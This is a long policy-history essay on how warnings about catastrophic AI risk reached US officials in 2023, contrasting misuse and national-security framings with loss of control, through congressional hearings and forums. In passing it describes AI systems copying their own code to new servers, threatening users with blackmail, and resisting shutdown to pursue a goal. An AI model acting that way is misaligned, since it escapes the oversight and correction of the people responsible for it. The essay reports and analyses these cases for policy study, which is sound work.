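# Misuse and National Security as a Route to Official Concern about Catastrophic AI Risk

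## Misuse, loss of control and the charge of science fiction

Governments hear two warnings about the most capable AI systems. The first is that a terrorist, a criminal or a hostile state could use one to make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The second is that the systems themselves could come to act against the wishes of the people who build and run them, in ways that nobody can stop. Many of the researchers and advocates who feared an AI catastrophe in 2023 held both fears. During that year, they increasingly emphasized the first when they spoke to Congress and to other governments, and they tied it to defence and to competition with rival states, above all China. They still disagree about whether that was a good choice.

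### What the terms mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many unrelated tasks, such as writing software and answering questions about biology. In the spring of 2023 the usual example was GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI had released that March.

Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain, calls this malicious use. Its examples range from fraud and blackmail to hacking by state-linked groups.

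An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. This need not involve anything like malice. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained a program to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot rather than to collect the coin, and nobody could have told the difference until the coin was moved.

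Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The examples are hypothetical. A system with access to cloud computers might, for instance, copy itself onto machines that its developer cannot reach and keep running after the developer has tried to shut it down. The main feared cause is misalignment, though a person could also set a system loose deliberately. According to Bengio and colleagues, the system would need abilities such as hiding what it does and planning over long periods, a tendency to use them against people's wishes, and a deployment that gives it the access to do damage, and all three would have to be present together.

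Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass deaths or worse, such as a pandemic that someone starts with an engineered virus. Existential risk is the extreme case, the end of humanity or of its prospects. Both terms describe the size of a harm, whereas misuse and loss of control are two ways a catastrophe could come about.

The line between misuse and loss of control is less firm than the definitions suggest. Richard Ngo, who had researched the question at OpenAI, proposed in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that the field should stop using the distinction. He argued that AI systems are turning from tools into agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Once someone has given an agent a harmful order and left it to work, what follows looks much like a case in which the agent went wrong unprompted. The defences also overlap, because monitoring users' requests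 and monitoring the system's actions require much the same equipment. This is persuasive as engineering advice, but the distinction has mattered a great deal in politics because the two concerns were received so differently.

### The science-fiction objection

On 30 March 2023 a reporter at the White House asked about an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, signed by more than a thousand people. It called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The reporter then quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, who had written that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". The transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (White House, 2023), records laughter at this point and several times afterwards. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" the reporter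 asked. Jean-Pierre answered that a "comprehensive process" was under way and thanked him for the drama. Another reporter then returned to the subject of an American journalist detained by Russia, and apologised for raising "a little more serious topic".

In early 2023 the warning was easy to laugh off, partly because what it described had never happened. The nearest thing was an early version of a leading chatbot that, as Bengio and colleagues recall, told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin them. That was unnerving, but it was text in a chat window. Even in February 2026 they could cite only rudimentary signs from laboratories, such as a model that, given the opportunity, copied to new servers what researchers had presented to it as its own code.

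People pictured dangerous AI through films, and the real risks were harder to convey because they were abstract. In May 2023 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and then the only member of Congress with a graduate degree in AI, drew this contrast in *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI* (2023). He set "evil robots with red laser eyes" against the real risks, which he called far more abstract but equally concerning. He was still making the contrast eighteen months later, when he was leading a House task force on AI. In *Road to Responsible AI* (2024), an interview with the Washington radio station WTOP, he said that the average American, asked about the chief dangers of AI, would describe a "Terminator" film, while the task force looked at serious issues such as disinformation and national security.

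The culprit in a loss of control was also unfamiliar, a machine that wanted power. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a Turing Award winner, thought the idea was confused. "Intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate," he told the Financial Times in October 2023, as Business Insider reported, adding that films like "The Terminator" had conditioned people to think otherwise. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* had made the same argument in evolutionary terms in 2019, saying that animals acquired a survival instinct, and with it an urge to dominate, because they had to evolve, and that AI never had to.

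This reply works well against the films but less well against the researchers. Misalignment, as they define it, requires only a goal that differs from the intended one and enough ability to pursue it, not an urge to dominate. A system could resist being switched off because it cannot finish its task once it is off. But explaining this takes a few minutes and some patience, whereas people understand the picture of the robot immediately.

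Timing was another objection. LeCun said that AI would need years or perhaps decades to reach human level, according to Verdict, a technology news site. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, had raised the worry generations earlier. That gave it respectable origins, but also made it easier to dismiss as a prediction that had not come true in some seventy years.

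Some critics accepted that AI posed risks but complained that distant fears crowded out present ones. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, said that current problems deserved full attention and that he doubted the more futuristic predictions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical review, cites him beside Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the preoccupation with extinction. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan answered the open letter in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, with *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They accepted that the long-term impact of AI needed thought, but wrote that "sci-fi worries have sucked up the oxygen" and drawn resources away from pressing risks. They counted security among those pressing risks, because attackers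 could hijack an AI assistant to leak its owner's data or shut down systems even if models became no more capable.

### Why bioweapons and hacking escaped it

An official who heard that AI might help someone make a weapon could imagine most of the scenario from past attacks. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway in 1995. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The WannaCry attack of 2017 locked computers around the world and disrupted hospitals in England, and the American and British governments blamed North Korea. A sect, a lone insider and a hostile state were all familiar kinds of perpetrator.

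They also had offices responsible for dealing with them. In the United States the FBI investigates such attacks, and the Department of Homeland Security has an agency for cyber defence. An international treaty has banned biological weapons since the 1970s. Many governments plan for CBRN threats (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) as a single category with its own specialists and budgets. These officials already believed in the danger, and the warning about AI added only the claim that a model might supply skills the attacker lacked. Specialists call this uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI model than with other tools, such as a search engine. Uplift can be tested, at least in principle. To take loss of control seriously, officials had to accept a new type of danger that no office was responsible for.

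The past attacks showed that such people existed, but not whether a chatbot would have made them more dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan also had doubts about one kind of misuse. In the same reply to the open letter, they classed floods of machine-made propaganda as a speculative harm, arguing that spreading disinformation had always been harder than writing it.

Evidence of misuse has grown unevenly since 2023. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) draws on incident records collected up to August 2026 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It finds many cases of misuse, with strong evidence for cyberattacks and fraud in particular. Concern about biological weapons rests more on tests. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop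 such weapons. Officials had little of this evidence in 2023, and their concern owed much to the familiarity of the threat.

### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023, two months after the laughter at the White House, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, tried to make the fear of human extinction respectable. Its *Statement on AI Risk* was a single sentence declaring that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a short preamble, the organisers explained that they had kept it brief because people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. They wanted to open up discussion and show those who shared the concern how many others did.

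The statement mattered because of who signed it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun for the research behind modern AI, and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates signed, as did Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who would later lead the House task force with Obernolte. A former United Nations high representative for disarmament and the head of a think tank on strategic weapons also signed. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), from the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, noted that leaders from Meta had not signed.

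The sentence left open how AI might cause extinction and what anyone should do about it, which made it easy to sign. A disarmament expert could be thinking of engineered viruses and a computer scientist of runaway machines. In the press release, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed malicious use among the "immediate" risks and described the threat to human existence as one that future AIs could pose, so he was already treating the two dangers separately. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who had signed, explained his decision two days later in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023). He expected to see new security risks coming long before they arrived, but he worried that AI and robots act on the physical world and are open to "class breaks", in which one flaw exposes every system of the same type. He concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

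Others rejected the premise. On the day the statement appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that the greatest risks of a technology come from the people who control it. But they also wrote that extinction risk "went mainstream" in 2023 and that the British prime minister's office had invoked it. In June, LeCun called the threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). An essay in Scientific American accused the companies of hinting at theoretical apocalypses to avoid talking about harms such as wage theft by management software. The statement had turned a subject treated as a joke into a dispute among eminent people, but officials still had no obvious next step.

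### How a warning reaches officials

The most visible route is the congressional hearing. A committee invites a few witnesses, who submit written testimony beforehand, summarise it aloud in about five minutes and then take questions. The Senate hearing of July 2023, at which Amodei and Bengio appeared, followed this format. Written testimony can run to many pages and cover every risk a witness cares about, but the spoken summary has to be selective, so it shows what the witness most wants members to remember.

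Much of the persuading happens in private. Advocates meet the aides who draft bills and prepare members' questions. Companies and agencies brief officials, sometimes on unpublished test results. These meetings leave little public trace, so anyone reconstructing what officials heard has to rely on hearings and published documents, which may give a lopsided picture.

The roundtable, a less formal session in which members talk with experts, falls between the two. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes one in April 2026 at which company executives and academics met a House subcommittee. Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", much the same question the reporter at the White House had asked three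 years earlier.

*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023) reports an experiment on what draws legislators' attention. Researchers working with an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. Some offices received a story, such as one about competition with China or about a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others received expert information or only a description of the think tank. The researchers then counted who clicked on the material or signed up for a webinar. According to their summary on The Living Library, stories raised engagement by 30 percent over the description alone. Expert information did about as well. Clicks and sign-ups don't show how a legislator will vote, and the experiment did not compare a story about misuse with one about loss of control. But it does suggest that a warning with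 a ready story can draw as much attention as one with data, and in 2023 warnings about bioweapons and China came with stories that did not sound like science fiction.

Researchers have also studied personal contact with lawmakers. To test whether information changes legislators' positions, the political scientist Adam Zelizer briefed about 75 members of a Southern state legislature on real bills, choosing at random which four of sixteen each member would hear about. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, presents the work as an optimistic account in which lawmakers do follow informed expertise.

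Word choice can also change what an audience thinks an issue is about, which political scientists call framing. In the classic demonstration, *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997) showed people one of two local news stories about the same Ku Klux Klan rally. One story treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a disruption of public order. Those who saw the free-speech version were more tolerant of the Klan. Hartman and Weber (2009), in *Who Said What?*, explain that a frame moves people to support or oppose a policy by highlighting certain considerations.

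If an AI model does well on a test about growing a virus, people can interpret the result in different ways. Under a misuse framing, which presents the danger mainly as what malicious people could do, the result is about terrorism. A national-security framing adds the foreign adversary, and the result becomes a reason to guard the model from theft and stay ahead of China. A researcher worried about misalignment might see a sign that AI abilities are growing faster than anyone's means of steering them. In Congress, the framing also affects who handles the issue, since committees on homeland security, the armed services and commerce have different staff, powers and habits. A security framing can also lead to exceptional powers and secrecy, a process that scholars call securitization.

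The people who led with misuse were therefore choosing an audience as well as an argument. Two questions about that choice recur in the rest of this account. The first is whether misuse won attention from officials that misalignment could not have won. The second is whether it drew away attention, money or legal cover that loss of control would otherwise have had.

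## What Congress and governments were told about frontier AI in 2023

On 8 March 2023, Jason Matheny testified about AI before the Senate's homeland security committee. Matheny was the president of RAND, a non-profit research organisation that runs research centres for the Department of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security. He had worked in the White House and directed the intelligence agencies' advanced research arm, so he knew the terms officials used. His testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023), named three grave dangers from people using AI: new cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation attacks and the design of advanced biological weapons. This warning differed from the talk of extinction that reporters laughed at in the White House press room three weeks later.

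He also explained why the government was badly placed to deal with them. Commercial companies outside the national-security system were driving the technology, which was advancing faster than agencies could reorganise. Most of the people able to assess it worked in the private sector. The technology also left few of the traces that intelligence officers use to tell a hostile programme from a harmless one.

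Matheny proposed eight actions, including that the government consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what people use it for, and consider a regulatory framework for AI. He also wanted it to gather more intelligence on AI developers in adversary states and spend more on biosecurity, because AI might help someone design pathogens much more destructive than those in nature. Loss of control was not on the list. The closest item called for safeguards in federal purchases of AI against systems "misbehaving due to accidents or adversaries".

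The senators heard about more than weapons that day. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-25* (2023), Matheny appeared with a computer scientist from Brown University and the head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group. On 19 April he told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that new cyber weapons and bioweapons without reliable defences kept him up at night. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he said the models behind them would most likely be stolen from the United States or built with American chips. By 22 June, when he gave the House science committee the testimony published as *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he had addressed committees responsible for homeland security, defence and science.

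### Altman's worst fear

Sam Altman of OpenAI testified on 16 May before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, alongside Christina Montgomery, who oversaw privacy and AI ethics at IBM, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of current AI. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened by playing a recording in which software imitated his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. He then cited the dangers of disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women and fraud, and said his "biggest nightmare" was the loss of huge numbers of jobs.

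Blumenthal then read Altman a sentence Altman had written in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI. It described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the worst danger to humanity's survival. "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," Blumenthal said, and asked whether Altman shared that concern, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, read out Altman's written statement about the end of humanity and suggested that it referred to unemployment, though he may simply have been steering towards the question he wanted to ask. Altman did not correct him. Instead, Altman answered at length about employment, predicted that the jobs of the future would be better, and advised the senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Marcus objected that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and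 pointed out that Altman had never said what it was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, and that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong". He still did not mention extinction or a machine that escapes its makers' control.

Loss of control came up later, in response to a question about reckless people. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could, intentionally or not, use the technology to kill everyone. He asked for two or three specific reforms. Altman proposed an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, safety standards that a model must meet before release, and independent audits. As an example of a test, he suggested checking whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild".

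Marcus wanted a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, while Montgomery preferred rules for particular uses and saw no need for a new agency. Many of the senators' questions were about elections, copyright, local newspapers and legal liability. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had asked ChatGPT for a song in the style of the country singer Garth Brooks and wanted to know who would own it. The CBS News headline, *Father of ChatGPT* (2023), quoted Altman's line about things going quite wrong but gave no detail about what might go wrong.

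### Three scientists on 25 July

Blumenthal's subcommittee met again on 25 July, four days after seven companies had given the White House voluntary safety commitments. Blumenthal called them "unspecific and unenforceable". The witnesses were Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. All three had signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk two months earlier, but they raised different concerns with the senators (Amodei 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*; Bengio 2023, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*; Russell 2023, *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*).

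| Witness | Main fear | Period | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | People using AI for large-scale biological attacks | Two to three years | Secure chips and trained models; compulsory testing before release; funding for the science of testing |
| Bengio | Malicious use, and loss of control of systems more capable than people | Human-level AI within a few years to two decades | Licences and audits; a treaty and a UN agency; research on safety and on defences against rogue AI |
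| Russell | Failure to keep power over machines stronger than their makers | No date, but prepare now | A new regulator; recall of systems that break safety rules; a compulsory off switch |

Amodei sorted the risks by when he expected them. The short-term risks, already present or imminent, were bias, privacy breaches, copyright disputes, factual errors and propaganda. Medium-term risks would come in two to three years, as models became much better at science and engineering. People could then misuse them to cause large-scale destruction, particularly with biology, and the models' new abilities might also alter the balance of power between nations. Long-term risks would grow as systems became able to act in the world by themselves. Such systems would be harder to control, and at the extreme a powerful one without safeguards might threaten humanity.

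Amodei wrote that the long-term risks "might sound like science fiction" but that he believed they were "at least potentially real". He then directed the subcommittee to the medium term because he had concluded that it might be best to approach the long-term risks indirectly. He gave them a single clause in his spoken summary. But when Blumenthal asked about them later, he volunteered that truly autonomous models might not come much later than the biological danger.

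Amodei's testimony centred on a six-month study by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts. It examined whether current models could supply specialist knowledge for making a biological weapon that people cannot get from Google or textbooks. The study found that models could fill in some of the difficult steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated the trend two to three years ahead and saw "a substantial risk" that models would be able to fill in all the missing pieces, which would allow many more people to carry out a large attack. His written testimony made this conditional on nobody putting suitable safeguards in place, but he left out the condition when he spoke.

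The finding and the forecast deserve different degrees of trust. The finding came from tests, but Amodei described them only "at a very coarse level of detail", so the senators could not judge how well Anthropic had run them. The forecast was an extrapolation that assumed general improvements would enable the models to handle the remaining steps. Researchers spent the following years testing that assumption.

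Amodei first asked the United States to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the trained models on companies' servers. He also asked for compulsory tests during training and before release, and for money to improve the tests, which he described as far cruder than those for cars and aircraft. Biology, hacking and radiological materials would have top priority, but the tests "could" also cover bias, privacy and the ability of autonomous systems to escape control. Later in the same list, he wrote that strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this might be necessary. He did not repeat this point in his opening statement, and no senator asked about it.

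Bengio treated misuse and loss of control as separate scenarios of comparable weight. In the first, someone uses an AI system to design a weapon or a computer virus. In the second, which he thought could emerge in as little as a few years, a capable system resists being switched off because that would prevent it from reaching the goal it was given. "This may sound like science fiction," he wrote, "but it is sound and real computer science."

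He compared setting an AI system's goal to drafting a contract, to explain why nobody could simply write a better goal. No contract can cover every circumstance, so the other party can keep to its letter and defeat its purpose. He said any lawmaker had seen citizens and companies do this with laws. A misaligned system would do the same, even if it knew what its designers meant. The argument suited its audience because it described the risk as the exploitation of loopholes rather than as a robot seeking power.

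Bengio proposed broader measures than Amodei. He wanted licences for people and companies with access to highly capable systems, independent audits, criminal penalties for deploying systems with dangerous abilities, and a treaty supported by a UN agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. He also wanted laboratories in several countries to develop defences against rogue AI, some of them classified. He told the hearing that more than one country should be involved because a government with power over a superhuman system might cease to be democratic. He estimated that the right regulation might reduce the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of a hundred, but did not say how he had arrived at that figure. It is best understood as meaning that regulation would help a great deal but would not be enough.

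Russell's testimony centred on what he called the problem of control, which he had worked on for a decade. He explained that a machine pursues exactly the objective its designers give it, just as King Midas got exactly the touch he had asked for. His example was social media, where algorithms trained to maximise clicks learned to manipulate users. With chatbots, he added, nobody knew what the objectives were, because the systems learn to imitate human writing and may pick up human goals along with it. He cited an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had told a New York Times journalist, over many pages, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

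Russell, too, discussed biological weapons in his testimony, listing them among the risks of existing systems after bias, disinformation and unemployment. He described an experiment at MIT in which chatbots gave students alarming advice about dangerous pathogens within an hour. He said that any system that gives such guidance, or that defames real people, should not remain on the market.

He declined to say when machines would match people in every area. He thought more data and computing power would probably not be enough and that several conceptual breakthroughs were still missing. But he warned against taking comfort from this. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard read about the speech and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

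Russell argued that AI providers should have to show that a product is safe before selling it, as in medicine and aviation. He said food-safety experts had told him that sandwiches were far more regulated than AI. He wanted the government to force companies to withdraw any system that breaks into other computers, copies itself, defames people or helps terrorists make weapons. Because this rule concerns what a system does, it would work equally well whether the fault lay with a malicious user or with the system's own objectives. Russell also expected the rule to change how companies spend their money, since a firm that could not prove the fault would never recur might go out of business. To stop people determined to evade the rules, he suggested hardware that would not run software without proof that it was safe.

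### What the senators asked and what the newspapers led with

Blumenthal said in his opening statement that the word he kept hearing from the public was "scary". He said people were gripped by the science-fiction image of a device out of control, copying itself and perhaps creating diseases, and he insisted that the danger was real and present. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican, feared a world in which one, two or three corporations control AI and act as governments. The questions followed these concerns, as the transcript published by Hendrix (2023) in *Transcript* shows.

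In the first round of questions, nobody asked about biological weapons or loss of control. Blumenthal asked about the integrity of the 2024 election. Hawley questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, reported in the press as a $300 million investment for at least a tenth of the company. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked about fake political advertisements and phone scammers who imitate a grandchild's voice. Blackburn asked about consumer privacy and the livelihoods of Nashville musicians.

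Blumenthal changed the subject in the second round. He imagined a superhuman AI that might "on its own" develop a pandemic virus, decide that Joe Biden should not be the next president, or contaminate Washington's water supply. The virus came from Amodei's testimony, but the idea of a machine acting by itself came from Bengio's and Russell's. He asked whether people could develop countermeasures in time. Later he asked about "safety brakes" for systems that replicate themselves, though he admitted that a model spreading like a virus seemed "a bit like science fiction". None of the other three senators who asked questions took up either danger directly. Hawley asked about chips, Kenyan workers who had screened violent and sexual text for OpenAI for very low pay, and whether Americans should be paid when companies train models on their data.

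Reporters based their story on Amodei's opening statement. Reuters wrote that senators of both parties had expressed alarm about malevolent uses of AI, "focusing on the possibility of AI being used to create a biological attack". The Malaysian newspaper The Star carried the story online under the headline *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023). The article and headline suggested more interest in the subject than the senators' questions had shown. The article quoted Amodei as saying that AI tools could fill in some of the steps, but left out the words that followed, "incompletely and unreliably". The next paragraph did report that AI could not yet help to build a biological weapon and that Amodei regarded this as a medium-term risk.

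Fox News began its report with the warning that bad actors around the world might be a few years from being able to carry out biological attacks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) emphasized weapons in its headline, though its first sentence also mentioned AI overtaking human intelligence. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Amodei saw an existential risk in the long term and a spread of bioweapons knowledge sooner. Amodei had given reporters a named weapon, a study and a date, whereas the problem Bengio and Russell described took several paragraphs to explain.

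People who followed AI safety closely had a different impression. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) commended the witnesses and senators for a substantive discussion of existential risks. The Center campaigned on these risks and chose quotations that supported its position, but the hearing included many such statements.

### What officials heard in private

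Officials also received some influential warnings in private. Amodei disclosed in his written testimony that Anthropic had recently briefed "a number of officials within the US government" and people at private research institutes on the biology study, and that all of them had found the results disquieting. He offered a more detailed private briefing to any senator who wanted one. Blumenthal seems to have already had such a conversation, since he mentioned it near the end of the hearing. He said that Anthropic had used leading biosecurity experts as testers while another company, as he recalled, had used graduate students, and he asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers.

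Officials at these briefings could see more of the evidence than the public could, but the company that made the model had chosen the experts, run the study and decided what to present. The only account of the officials' reaction in the testimony is Amodei's. There were sound reasons for secrecy, since a full report on which steps a chatbot could help with might have been useful to an attacker, but it meant that outsiders could not confirm or dispute the finding.

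In August 2024, Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) made public a more theatrical briefing, given to White House officials on how AI could teach people to make dangerous viruses. Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector who led the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, entered the White House grounds with a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly, using a recipe supplied by a chatbot.

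The box was a memorable demonstration that a chatbot could provide a recipe and that an expert could gather the ingredients. But because Casagrande was an expert, the test tubes could not show whether a novice with the same chatbot would have managed the assembly, which is the question uplift depends on.

### China, and the requests that went with it

Foreign adversaries came up early in the testimony, usually in connection with chips. Matheny told the homeland security committee that China aimed to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and that both China and Russia were pursuing military uses of AI. For this reason, he asked for tracking of computing hardware and more intelligence on foreign developers. At the May hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, raised the subject, telling Altman that no international arrangement would be quite right if it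 left out "the China part of it". Altman had argued in his opening statement that American leadership was critical because powerful AI should develop "with democratic values in mind".

Amodei linked the threat from adversaries most closely to the case for regulation. He wrote that securing the supply chain would maintain America's lead, keep the technology away from bad actors, and give the country "breathing room" to impose rigorous standards on its own companies without losing that lead. This answered the objection that safety rules would hand victory to China, and it made export controls and domestic regulation parts of one policy. It also meant that the argument for testing now relied partly on the argument for staying ahead, which a senator could accept without supporting testing.

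At the hearing, a proposal to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands turned within minutes into a discussion of industrial policy. Hawley took up the supply-chain request and asked whether to restrict or ban components made in China. Amodei replied that he did not know much about that issue and worried more about a state or criminal group stealing an American model. Hawley then asked what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to AI production. Amodei agreed that Taiwan was a "hotspot" and urged the government to build chip plants at home faster, since he thought they would take five to seven years and the "very scary applications" only two or three. Hawley concluded that the United States should decouple from China at every possible point of the supply chain.

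The other two witnesses were less inclined to see China chiefly as a rival. Russell, who had visited its main AI institutions a month before, said Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat. He described Chinese language models as mostly inferior copies and thought Britain was America's closest competitor in basic research. Bengio wanted to work with allies on defences, some of them secret, but also to agree on basic safety rules with China, because both computer and biological viruses can cross borders.

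RAND raised the matter again on 19 September, when Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist there, testified at a hearing with experts from two other Washington research centres (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-136*, 2023). The first of his six requests was for a requirement on computing clusters large enough to train powerful AI. He also advised the government to cooperate with allies and communicate responsibly with competitors, a position closer to Bengio's than to Hawley's.

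### The forums of December

That autumn, Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, ran a parallel series of closed AI Insight Forums with Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. Senators met invited executives, researchers and advocates, who also submitted written statements. At one forum Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the March open letter calling for a pause in training, made the case against superintelligence without relying on the threat of bioweapons. He wrote in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* that the leading companies were openly trying to build the most dangerous category of AI, and that their own executives had acknowledged the result could be catastrophic. He argued that the benefits people had so far conceived of did not require more powerful systems.

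The eighth forum, on "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", met on 6 December, after President Biden had signed an executive order on AI and Britain had held its summit at Bletchley Park. Until then, senators had heard about misalignment mainly in passing. Some guests argued that there was little danger of a doomsday scenario. Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, traced most such scenarios to fears of a god-like AI and called it misleading to claim that developers were playing God (Omaar 2023, *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*). Andrew Ng, a prominent computer scientist and investor, argued that AI was a general-purpose technology with many good uses, surrounded by "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" (Ng 2023, *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*).

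A ninth forum, on national security, took place the same day. Because Schumer had given doomsday risks a separate session, a senator who was unpersuaded by them could still discuss China and weapons without deciding whether machines might one day escape control.

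## The case for leading with misuse

Dario Amodei made this case most plainly in his written testimony for the July 2023 hearing. He conceded that the long-term risks "might sound like science fiction" and said that their "abstract and distant nature" made them hard to approach through policy. He wrote that, in his company's view, governments might do better to address them indirectly, by first dealing with nearer risks that would "serve as practice".

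Amodei used the word "practice" to suggest that a government that learned to test models, protect them from theft and hold companies to a standard because of bioweapons would already have much of what it needed when AI systems became harder to control. He was not asking senators to worry about bioweapons instead of loss of control.

This practice argument depends on two claims. The first is that misuse is the better place to start, and the second is that whatever governments build against misuse will also help against loss of control. Someone can agree that misuse is the easier subject and still doubt the second claim.

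### Why start with misuse

Timing was one reason to lead with misuse. Amodei told the senators to make policy for the technology that would exist in two or three years. By his figures, the number of chips used to train a model grew two- to fivefold a year, chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and algorithms doubled in efficiency every year. Multiplied together, these trends increase effective computing power roughly six- to twentyfold each year. He expected AI to give dangerous help with biology within the period that a new law would cover, but he gave no date for a threat to humanity as a whole. Although extinction would be more severe, he gave misuse priority in testing because of its "mix of imminence and severity".

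Misuse is also easier to test for. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of safety commitments that depend on what a model can do, explains how in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He defines an if-then commitment as a developer's promise to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delay its work if they are not. In his example, the trigger is a model that could give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

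The ideal experiment would ask two groups of people, one with a model and one without, to build and release a biological weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can approximate it. They can give volunteers laboratory tasks that use a harmless substitute, or have a human expert play the part of a future AI over a chat service to find out which steps people need the most help with. The cheapest and most common method is to ask the model questions about biology. These tests are possible because people know what steps a successful attack involves. There is no such list of steps for loss of control, and testers have to find out what a system would do if it had the opportunity, as well as what it can do.

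Misuse also involves a culprit whose motives need no explanation. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued that somebody able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while the disturbed loner who might want to do it lacks the skill. A model that could guide the loner through each step would supply that skill. He thought the best objection, which he had rarely heard, was that such people may not have the patience for a project lasting months. He called this "very flimsy protection", since the motive has to arise only once.

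The argument also relies on existing institutions. Amodei proposed in 2023 that NIST, a federal agency, should oversee testing because measurement and standards were already its job. Weapons agencies have knowledge that no company can supply, since much of what the government knows about weapons of mass destruction is classified.

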